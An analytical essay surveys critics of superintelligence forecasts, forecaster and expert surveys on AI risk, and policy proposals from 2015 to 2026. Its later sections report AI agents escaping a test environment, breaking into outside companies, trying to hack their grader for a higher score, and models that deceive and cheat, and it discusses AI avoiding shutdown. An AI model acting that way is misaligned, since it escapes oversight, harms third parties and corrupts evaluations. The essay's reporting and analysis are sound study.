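Some critics think that "can it happen?" has no answer, because "intelligence far beyond the human" does not describe anything definite. They see intelligence as a loose collection of abilities, with no single quantity that a machine could have more of. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote a version of this doubt from a 2019 interview with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, which describes intelligence as a "conglomerate of a bunch of different heuristics that are all task specific". They reply that a machine that mastered all our heuristics would still be dangerous.

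The idea of a superintelligence makes sense even if intelligence cannot be measured on a single scale. Suppose Ada scores 9 for mathematics and 3 for diplomacy, while Ben scores 4 and 7. If both subjects count equally, Ada is ahead by 12 to 11. If diplomacy counts double, Ben is ahead by 18 to 15. Until somebody chooses the weights, there is no fact about which of them is more intelligent. But a machine that scores 10 and 8 is ahead of both whatever the weights. A superintelligence is like this machine, since by definition it beats the best humans at practically every intellectual task.

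Claims about growth are harder to defend. If the machine's successor scores 20 and 9, it is better, but nobody can say whether its intelligence has doubled. The objection is therefore stronger against the claim that intelligence would grow rapidly than against the claim that superintelligence is possible. It is strongest against Chalmers's thesis that design ability rises in proportion to intelligence, because proportions require a scale. If he replaces intelligence with a narrower capacity, such as skill at designing AI, he still has to show that this skill can be measured.

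Anissimov would presumably have called this a feasibility critique, but it weakens warnings about superintelligence as much as promises of it. The rough test of asking whether a working system would change a critic's mind also fails here, because nobody can build an example of something that has no definition.

Eden discusses another critic who fits neither kind. The physicist Eric Chaisson compares galaxies, living things and machines by energy rate density, the amount of energy that flows through each gram of a system per second. This figure has risen with every major step in cosmic history. Chaisson accepts that change is accelerating and expects superintelligence to be the next evolutionary leap. He does not say that it would be bad, only that it would not be a singularity, because he sees no reason to call it more important than earlier leaps.

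His argument has some force against Vinge, who thought that our models would fail at that point. If one trend continues through the event, we may learn something from it about what follows. But the argument offers little comfort, because an event that is minor on a cosmic scale can still be a catastrophe for those living through it, as the extinction of the dinosaurs was.

### Criticism of the believers

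Other critics focus less on the forecast than on the people who make it. Several contributors to Eden's book regarded the singularity as a religious idea, and the novelists Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross used the mocking phrase "rapture of the nerds" as a title. The best-known recent version of this criticism is political. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the drive to build AGI comes from a family of ideologies, including transhumanism, singularitarianism and longtermism, and that the values behind it are rooted in the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement.

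Disreputable origins don't refute a belief, but they matter to anyone who relies on the believers' word. Suppose a layman thinks superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of arriving this century, and then learns that a group of experts expects it. If such experts would say so 90 per cent of the time when it was coming and 30 per cent of the time when it was not, their opinion should raise his estimate to 25 per cent. If their ideology would make them say so 90 per cent of the time in either case, his estimate should stay at 10 per cent. When the ideology objection succeeds, it removes one reason to believe the forecast but gives no reason to believe the opposite. It has no effect on someone who has examined the technical arguments for himself.

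People also criticise the sceptics' motives. Yampolskiy attributes much scepticism to conflicts of interest, and compares AI companies to tobacco companies that assured the public that cigarettes were safe. He quotes a suggestion by Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, that some people reject news about superintelligence because it threatens their sense of self-worth. Some believers may be motivated by a longing for immortality, and some sceptics by their salaries, but these motives are not evidence about machines.

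Eden complains that attacks of this sort try to end the debate. He found it unusual for critics in a scientific controversy to dispute whether the subject was legitimate at all, and he noticed that they often attacked the plots of films. In *Terminator*, a malevolent machine hunts people down, but the careful accounts reject that story and describe the danger of a machine that is indifferent to people. He is right that refuting a film does not refute the careful accounts. But a critic who has read them may still ask whether their authors would have found them convincing without a prior hope or fear.

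Gebru and Torres have a second argument that does not depend on anyone's motives. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what loads it has to carry. A machine that is supposed to do anything has no such specification, so Gebru and Torres think that nobody can properly test its safety, and they want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead. Developers can answer that they test for particular dangers, such as help with weapons, without needing a complete list of uses. This only partly answers the objection, because a good result on the listed dangers is weak evidence about the unlisted ones. The two-part division fits Gebru and Torres's argument well enough, because the premise is about what engineers can test, the conclusion is about what they should build, and a reader can judge each separately.

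### Harm from machines that fail

In December 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton divided AI's critics into two camps in *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, a column for the newsletter Platformer. He called the camps "AI is fake and sucks" and "AI is real and dangerous". He associated the first with outside critics who write newsletters and social media posts, and the second with people who build AI or study it professionally. As he described it, the first camp holds that large language models cannot lead to superintelligence, that making them bigger brings diminishing returns, that these limits are permanent and that the industry will never recover its investment. Newton placed himself in the second camp.

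The camps seem to match Anissimov's two kinds of objection, stated more bluntly. Newton's evidence that AI was real included ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users and plans to spend a quarter of a trillion dollars on infrastructure the following year. He also listed things AI had done that year, such as restoring a patient's lost voice and piecing together fragments of the Epic of Gilgamesh. As evidence of danger, he quoted Amazon's security chief, who said attempted attacks had risen from about 100 million to 750 million a day within six or seven months.

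"Real" has two meanings here. Newton defined it as a genuine innovation that would probably sustain a large and profitable industry, and he had good evidence for that. But his sceptics' most important conclusion was that superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon, and a product can have 300 million users without being a step towards superintelligence.

Newton named the psychologist Gary Marcus as the source of the first camp's ideas. Marcus answered the next day in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* that he belonged to neither camp and that Newton's choice was a false dichotomy. He believed that AGI would come, "just not soon", and that it would need new ideas beyond larger language models. He thought current models were already dangerous, because a system that gets facts wrong can still produce propaganda and deepfakes, or help to aim a weapon.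 Although he strongly expected diminishing returns, he was unwilling to risk humanity on that prediction. He thought even a 5 per cent chance that he was wrong was enough reason to start preparing at once, since a global treaty might take a decade.

Marcus therefore doubts predictions of how and when the singularity will arrive, but still wants urgent precautions against it. These positions are consistent, but a scheme that assigns each critic to a single camp cannot describe someone who holds both.

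Edward Ongweso Jr. and Benjamin Riley also replied quickly. In "The phony comforts of useful idiots", published in the newsletter The Tech Bubble, Ongweso complained that Newton's scheme ignored money, political economy and actual harms, and that it lumped very different technologies together as "AI". In *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, Riley tried to improve on the scheme. Willison (2024), a programmer whom Riley used as an example, reports that Riley proposed at least nine groups. Willison's group, the technical sceptics, enjoys finding out what the systems can do and seeing their weird mistakes. People can do this without having a view on whether superintelligence is possible or desirable.

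The most useful reply came from David Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University. In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, he distinguishes two ways a new technology can go wrong. In the first, it works as intended, but on a much larger scale and with unexpected results. In the second, institutions come to depend on it although nobody has fixed its flaws.

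Karpf's example is ShotSpotter, a system that uses microphones on buildings and utility poles to locate gunfire for the police. In 2012 the *New York Times* reported a debate about privacy, after sensors in New Bedford, Massachusetts, recorded a loud street argument during a fatal shooting. Critics then assumed that the system worked and asked whether anyone should build it. In 2024 the *Times* reported an audit that found the system was wasting New York police officers' time. By Karpf's account, the system's error rates had always been too high, a problem the earlier debate had missed, and police departments had spent millions on the system and harassed innocent people because of it.

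A gunshot detector can pass a laboratory test and then fail in a city, as some invented figures show. Suppose it recognises 95 per cent of gunshots and mistakes 5 per cent of other loud noises for gunshots. In a laboratory test with equal numbers of each, 95 per cent of its alarms are correct. Suppose also that only one loud noise in a hundred on real streets is a gunshot. Then 10,000 loud noises include 100 gunshots, and the same device produces 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only 16 per cent of its alarms are correct.

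Objections of Karpf's second type combine both of Anissimov's kinds. The critic says that people should not use a system because it cannot do what it is meant to do. He would withdraw the complaint if somebody repaired the system, so the rough test would class it as a feasibility objection, but that label omits the harm the system did to people. The same thing could happen with superintelligence. A government might put its air defences under a system because its maker described it as wiser than any general, and that description might be false. Someone who is certain that superintelligence will never come has more reason to fear this mistake than someone who thinks the system really is wiser than any general.

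It helps to distinguish objections to a future machine from objections to what people do now because they expect it. Karpf mentions Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists because he expected AI to replace them within five years. If medical schools had followed it, patients would have suffered from a shortage of radiologists before any machine could replace them.

Karpf and Newton also disagreed about whose wrong predictions to forgive. Newton was impatient with critics who dismissed each model and then moved on to the next one's failings. He pointed out that GPT-4 had solved all the problems Marcus had used to show the failings of earlier models. Marcus said that the newer models had probably learned those examples and still failed on slight variations. In a second reply, *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, he added that few sceptics denied the rapid gains of 2020 to 2022,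 and said his point was that later gains were smaller. Karpf thought the industry had made at least as many bad predictions as its critics, and he prefers to judge predictions more severely the more powerful the people behind them are. When Elon Musk told people not to invest in high-speed rail because his tunnels would make it obsolete, Karpf took this as an attempt to block a competitor rather than an honest forecast.

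His rule is a good way to decide which forecasts to check first, but it doesn't help decide which are correct. On that question, events have favoured Newton. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, and METR's study of Anthropic found faster progress. Marcus had allowed for improvement if developers added something besides more data and computing power. Some of the gains did come from new training methods, so he can say that he allowed for them, but people who thought the limits were permanent cannot.

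### Forecasters who disagree about the risk

Newspaper debates tend to attract people who enjoy arguing. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a more patient attempt to find out what divides the two sides. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited eleven people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and eleven who were concerned that it would. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting many kinds of events, and the other two were specialists in the field. All the concerned participants were specialists. For eight weeks in the spring of 2023, both groups read, made forecasts and argued with each other online. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

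"Existential catastrophe" meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. "Powerful AI" meant AI that outperforms humans at the thinking required in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields. The third row of the table covers a wider range of disasters, including the loss of half the population and very low human well-being.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
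|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The first two rows show that the sceptics about AI risk, like the concerned group, considered powerful AI very likely this century. If we assume that a catastrophe would require powerful AI, the sceptics' forecasts imply about a 0.13 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2100 if powerful AI is developed, and the concerned group's imply about 23 per cent. These figures are approximate because they come from dividing medians, but the gap is far too wide for that to matter. Swapping the two groups' forecasts for powerful AI would not noticeably change their estimates of catastrophe.

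The groups did, however, disagree about the timing of a *singularity*. Powerful AI in this study means AI roughly as good as people, and they agreed about when that would arrive but not about how soon anything far beyond the human level would follow. The last row shows that they were 405 years apart on when AI would have as much power over humans as humans now have over other species. Some sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still required people, or thought that machines would also need strong physical abilities before they could do severe damage. A survey that covers only human-level AI will miss this disagreement.

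Timing also explains much of the apparent disagreement about danger. Over a thousand years, the two groups' estimates of severe harm were fairly close. The concerned group expected most of that danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole millennium. The comparison is imperfect because the thousand-year question included outcomes much milder than extinction, and the sceptics may have been thinking mainly of those.

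Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main sources of the disagreement: how long AI will take to far surpass humans in every relevant field, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it will remain for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. All four are questions of fact, although only the first sounds like a feasibility question. Differences in values played little part. Many sceptics found their own low estimates of the risk worryingly high, and one saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance that most of humanity would die.

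Values may still divide people. Nearly everyone opposes extinction, so a study about extinction is unlikely to reveal moral disagreement. Moravec, who would have been content for robots to succeed us, might have agreed with the concerned group's forecasts without understanding why they were upset.

The researchers also looked for a **crux**, a question whose answer will be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates of the risk. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A positive finding would worry the sceptics, who distrusted long theoretical arguments but would respond to demonstrations. If years passed without such a finding, the concerned group would relax a little. But the researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents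 only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. AI's near-term economic effects and many of the usual measures of its progress were not strong cruxes.

The study is much better evidence of why people disagree than of how common each view is. It had twenty-two participants, whom the organisers chose because they disagreed. The organisers found the concerned participants through their funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community. The forecasts also date from 2023, before most of the progress that people now argue about.

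### A survey of AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of a broader sample. Of the 1,090 people emailed, most had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, a higher bar than the forecasters' powerful AI. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows six of the statements, with the share of all respondents who agreed and the average rating in each profession.

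| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare that we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
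| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

In this sample, views on the two questions were related. The safety researchers were the most likely to think that existing methods could produce AGI and by far the least likely to call the risks overstated. On Tegmark's grid, they would be near the "soon and bad" corner, and many of the academics would be towards the opposite one.

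There are several possible explanations. People who believe that AGI is near and dangerous are more likely to become safety researchers. If AGI arrives sooner, there will also be less time for precautions, so it is reasonable to think it would be more dangerous. Finally, the first statement combines a forecast with a judgement about what deserves worry. Someone who expects AGI in fifty years but wants to prepare now cannot give a clear answer, so a correlation between that statement and the others may come partly from its wording.

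The numbers for safety researchers should be read with particular caution. Field reports that they made up 9.3 per cent of respondents, and each of their averages is a whole number of sevenths, which suggests that only seven rated the statements. Most came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. The response rate was about 10 per cent, so people with strong opinions may also be overrepresented.

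Field finds that the experts cluster around two views of AI. Some see it as a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and that people can switch off. Others expect an uncontrollable agent that will try to preserve itself. Field also asked how soon people *should* build AGI, and the experts' answers depended heavily on whether they thought AI could be controlled. Those who wanted AGI soon gave an average rating of 3.4 to the statement that we can always turn off badly behaved AIs, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it built.

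Calling this a disagreement about desirability is correct but misleading, since the word suggests a clash of values. The statement about the welfare of AIs comes closest to a moral question, and Field found that it correlated little with the other beliefs. He also says that support for it was similar across the professions, which seems too strong. Academics and people in industry gave it nearly the same average rating, but safety researchers rated it a full point higher than everyone else.

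Some experts do not belong in either cluster. Forty-two per cent agreed that AGI is too far away to worry about, and 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19 per cent must have agreed with both statements. They may have been careless, but more likely many of them were worried about something other than AGI. One respondent described Karpf's second failure mode, writing that neural networks could never produce AGI but that people could certainly use AI where it was inappropriate, for example to control a vehicle directly.

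Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Sixty-three per cent of the experts knew little or nothing about **instrumental convergence**, the idea that agents with very different goals tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation. People who knew the term were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that answer. The causation may also run the other way, because people who are already worried about AI read more about its risks.

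Two attempts to change people's minds count against the explanation. Field gave each participant one of four short texts, including an extract from Joy's essay and, for comparison, a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. None had a clear effect. A short text may be too little, but the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and learned to summarise their opponents' arguments well. Their median estimate rose only from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, though many participants did not attribute their changes to anything they heard in the discussions.

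For both groups, one of the most informative questions about the future was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think it is probably sensible to treat this as evidence, because trusted peers who become more worried may have learned something new. But it also means that opinions within each group are not independent, so eleven sceptics who are influenced by each other's views are weaker evidence than eleven who reached the same view separately.

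## What each kind of objection asks of policy on superintelligence

People who agree on the forecast often want opposite policies, because their policy views also depend on beliefs that the six steps don't cover, about other harms, what governments can enforce and what rivals will do. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a century away may want strict laws on the AI that exists today, or no new laws at all. Someone who expects it in five years and fears it may want to ban it, slow it down, or build it before anyone less careful does.

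### Slow diffusion and resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, base a detailed policy programme on doubt about superintelligence. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over several decades while people stayed in control. They expect AI to become far more capable and allow that it might even speed up AI research without limit. They mainly doubt that these advances would quickly matter outside the laboratory.

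A newly invented method, such as the large language model, makes little difference until developers turn it into products and people change how they work. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners did not gain much until they rebuilt their factories around the production line. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

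Narayanan and Kapoor expect **diffusion**, the spread of a technology through society, to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, a maker of hospital software, had a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made. Driverless cars took over two decades to improve through repeated trials and feedback because they could not safely be left to learn by crashing. The program AlphaZero used a similar loop to master games in a few hours by playing against itself.

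This is good evidence about hospitals and roads, but weaker evidence about AI research. A laboratory can start using its own new model the next day, without asking a regulator or retraining hospital staff. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic was in this kind of work. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that faster research does little good or harm until people use the results, and most of their case depends on that reply.

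Narayanan and Kapoor also think that superintelligence, as usually imagined, is an incoherent idea. They focus instead on power, the ability to change one's surroundings, which people gain by using tools. They therefore think the fair comparison is between a machine and a person who has machines to help. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The comparison is reassuring only while the person contributes something. In chess, they grant, a human partner can hardly do better than play whatever the program suggests. They expect few other important tasks to be like chess, but redefining intelligence cannot establish that forecast.

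Narayanan and Kapoor favour **resilience**, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, over **nonproliferation**, which means limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI. Resilience measures include early warning systems, better defences for computer networks, protection for whistleblowers and a healthy free press. Nonproliferation measures include licences for developers and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such limits would be hard to enforce, because the necessary knowledge is widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They also argue that limits would leave many products dependent on a few models, so that one flaw could affect them all, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Finally, they believe a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of beliefs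 that reasonable people can reject.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who view AI as a normal technology, do not think that policymakers can just compromise between their view and the fear of superintelligence. Some measures, such as early warning and more research on risks, help whichever view is right, but others help if one is right and do harm if the other is. For example, open models give defenders better tools if AI is a normal technology, but they could make a superintelligence impossible to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to promote openness cautiously and to be ready to change course. The weakness of this advice is that nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

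They also reject the expected-loss calculations used to justify precautions. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, but AI catastrophes have no such record, and forecasters' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe as a measurement. But a government that allows open release is still acting as though the danger were small enough to accept, even if it never estimates the probability.

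### What the critics and authors have said since

Narayanan and Kapoor clarified their position in 2026, after the journalist Derek Thompson accepted their account of AI's slow effect on jobs but not their calm about its dangers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they acknowledge that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Slow diffusion therefore doesn't protect a hospital from a criminal who wants to break into its computers. They rely instead on the claim that defenders can keep up with misuse.

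Narayanan and Kapoor take their evidence from the history of computer security. Programs that find software flaws automatically have far exceeded human ability for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders used the same tools to find and repair the flaws, and they had an advantage over attackers because they had better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the change was painful, and that for a time fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They don't expect AI's arrival to go smoothly by default either, and they name schools, hospitals and power grids among the places that need help now.

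They call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people because of harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the better its justification must be. This is a sensible standard for misuse, where the developer makes a tool and somebody else commits the crime. It fits loss of control less well. If a company's own system escaped and did damage, the company would be directly responsible, so restricting the company would burden the right party.

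Resilience also has a feasibility problem, because it requires legislatures, agencies, hospitals and small businesses to act at roughly the same time. Narayanan and Kapoor say the American government has done little of what they recommend, and they blame decades of accumulated vetoes and procedures. They warn that governments that do not invest in resilience will be forced into more onerous and less effective measures. A reader who shares their low opinion of the government's competence may wonder whether a policy that depends on so many people doing their jobs is more realistic than inspecting a few companies.

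Other critics reject the forecast itself. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including slow diffusion, "speed limits" on progress and the idea that people can control AI without aligning it. It also objects to classing some dangers as speculative and then giving them low priority. This last disagreement would remain even if both sides had the same forecast, since it concerns how much a government should do about a danger it can neither confirm nor rule out.

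The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* accepts much of the policy for the opposite reason. It argues that an effect can arrive gradually at first and still be unlike anything before it. On this view, AI is so powerful that the United States and its allies must not slow their defences while their adversaries speed up their attacks. People can therefore oppose limits on AI whether they consider it ordinary or extraordinary.

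### One doubt, opposite programmes

People who doubt superintelligence can still support regulating AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, then discrimination, surveillance, inequality and the decline of the free press matter more than any machine catastrophe. They note that companies in many industries, from steamboats to meatpacking, competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the cost. A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, observes that their argument against drastic intervention does not extend to laws on deepfakes, misinformation, lost jobs or environmental damage. The reviewer also expects people to misread the word "normal", but thinks the misreading may be useful.

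Some writers use the same doubt to argue that regulation should have different targets. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, argued that AI would be disruptive "superintelligence or no", and that it was part of a decades-long growth in the role of mathematics and data. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* complains that political energy is focused on speculative future systems. Its examples include the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, which became part of the AI Security Institute, and a section of the European Union's AI Act. These show that governments have given attention to future systems, but the AI Act also regulates present harms, as Noema acknowledges.

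Others have used the same doubt to argue against interference. In 2015 Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, accused people who worried about advanced AI of "Luddite-induced paranoia" (the Luddites were English workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century). According to Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, Atkinson wrote in his report that it should not even be debatable that superhuman AI was "a long, long way off", and he treated research on long-term safety as unnecessary and a threat to funding.

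Atkinson and the writers who want laws on present harms disagree about whether today's AI does serious damage and whether laws would prevent more harm than they caused. They might agree on the year superintelligence will arrive, and a better forecast of it would not settle either question.

### Doubt as a political tool

Companies have promoted doubt before to avoid regulation. From the 1950s, the tobacco industry encouraged the public to think that the link between smoking and cancer was unproven. Other industries later did much the same with acid rain and global warming. Such a campaign can delay legislation without winning the scientific argument, as long as the question still looks open.

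Superintelligence would suit such a campaign unusually well. Nobody can observe a superintelligence yet, so the uncertainty is real and hard to remove. Many of the people who understand the technology best also earn their living from it, and some AI companies run the social networks and search engines through which the public would follow the debate. A company would also not need to pay people to express doubt, because many honest sceptics already do.

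These are reasons for suspicion, not evidence. Good evidence would show that someone's public doubts differ from their private beliefs, as with ExxonMobil, whose own scientists confirmed the science of climate change while its publicity campaigns professed scepticism. As of 2018, there was little sign of this in the debate about superintelligence. Sceptics were not buying advertisements, and much of the argument took place politely in academic journals. Researchers had identified 45 projects working towards artificial general intelligence, and only two of them dismissed the risks.

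The suspicious cases from that time all had innocent explanations. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, was publicly sceptical about superintelligence, and one observer guessed, perhaps correctly, that he wanted people to think of software as friendly and tame. AI professors had a reason to play down grand predictions, because the British government's research council had sharply cut its support for the field after a damning report in 1973. A professor who remembered those years might have been protecting his grants, or might have learned to distrust such predictions.

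The same goes for the sceptics of the 2020s. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the opponents who came together against a California AI safety bill in 2024 included companies defending their interests, and scholars and advocates who thought the state was exceeding its authority. The companies' presence does not show that the scholars were insincere.

A company may also express alarm about superintelligence to appear responsible, much as polluters advertise their concern for nature, in the hope that legislators will trust it to regulate itself. Whether a speaker expresses doubt or alarm, it helps to ask what the speaker says in private and whether the speaker gives up anything by taking the public position. Most of the leading companies have now moved from doubt to alarm, so it has become more urgent to ask whether their alarm is strategic.

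### From a safety agenda to a prohibition

In 2015, hardly anyone who feared superintelligence was asking governments to stop it. Russell and Tegmark answered Atkinson's charge for the Future of Life Institute, where Tegmark was president. They wrote that the goal of their movement was "not to slow down AI research" but to make sure it could continue, by guaranteeing that AI stayed beneficial. They could point to $10 million from Elon Musk for safety research and another $15 million from the Leverhulme Foundation. They argued that the hardest safety questions might take decades to answer, so researchers should start at once even if superintelligence was far off. They added that a bad accident might damage public confidence and slow research more than safety work would.

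Ten years later, the same institute asked for a prohibition. This does not show that Atkinson had been right about its motives. A safety researcher who expects to have decades can sensibly ask for grants, and may later ask for a halt on finding that the machines are coming before the safety problems are solved.

The demands on the institute's side and elsewhere changed several times.

| Date | What people asked for | When the restraint would end |
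|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After six months |
| October 2025 | A prohibition on developing superintelligence | Not before scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it |
| July 2026 | Tools for slowing automated AI research | No restraint yet |
| September 2026 | Slower improvement of AI capabilities | No date; developers and outside evaluators would have to confirm that safeguards are adequate |

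The 2023 open letter, as copied on Longterm Wiki, covers more than safety engineering. Its signatories ask whether we *should* automate all jobs, including the fulfilling ones, or develop minds that might eventually replace us. They say such decisions do not belong to "unelected tech leaders", and that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. The six-month pause they proposed was a first step, too short to settle these questions, and their principle could have justified a much longer pause.

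The Statement on Superintelligence, which the institute released on 22 October 2025, dropped the time limit. In Asia Times, one signatory stressed that it called for a global ban rather than a temporary pause. As Hardin quotes it, the statement calls for a prohibition "not lifted before" scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from the left and the right.

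Under the wording "not lifted before", both conditions are necessary, but they may not be sufficient. Scientists would have to agree that developers *will* build superintelligence safely, which is harder to establish than that they could, because it depends on how careful the developers are. The statement does not specify who would judge whether consensus or buy-in exists. AI experts disagree about whether catastrophic risks are overstated, so they are unlikely to reach a consensus on safety soon, and the prohibition would probably last a long time.

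The prohibition also covers less than the pause proposed in 2023. The pause would have stopped particular training runs at once, whereas the prohibition applies only to superintelligence, so a company could accept it in principle while training ever more capable systems. To enforce the prohibition, a government would need a limit that inspectors can check before training begins, such as a maximum amount of computation. No such limit can correspond exactly to superintelligence, because nobody knows in advance how capable a new system will be.

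### The companies ask for a slower pace

In 2026 the demand also came from within the AI industry. In June, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in which he compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings*. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted mandatory tests for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

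On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

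A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*, the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and three of Anthropic's co-founders. The signatories said that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the means to coordinate a slowdown. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

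*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the signatories' request as help in building the means to slow development if that ever becomes necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories disagree among themselves, and the modest wording probably helped so many to sign. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, endorsed the letter but wanted to go somewhat further. The letter is good evidence that many insiders are worried about automated research, but not that they agree on a remedy.

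The lead lawmakers behind three state laws on advanced AI also took up the idea, in an appeal published in September by the New York State Assembly (2026). They thought that coordinated efforts to pace development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They called on the laboratories to work together to slow down, whereas the companies' employees were asking the government for help.

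Amodei went further that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), saying that companies must slow the improvement of AI capabilities now. One reason was that AI had begun to help substantially with building its successors. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He worried that in six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

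His plan has three parts. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees, so the evaluators could check how models are trained as well as the finished products. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would help, because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult. Third, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first part at once, and OpenAI followed.

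Amodei still thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense. He says the models of the time could not act coherently in the world, so studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He expects an extra year or two to be much more useful now, because current models sometimes deceive and cheat, and researchers can examine how.

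This is a good argument about laboratory research, but legislatures also needed time. Amodei himself complains that legislation moves slowly. A legislature that had begun serious work in 2023 might have had a law ready by 2026, even if the 2023 models were uninformative.

In November 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that the outside world already limits the speed of AI, but Amodei wants the law to set a limit inside the laboratory, where outside obstacles have the least effect. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* calls the use of AI to design better AI the biggest question in this debate.

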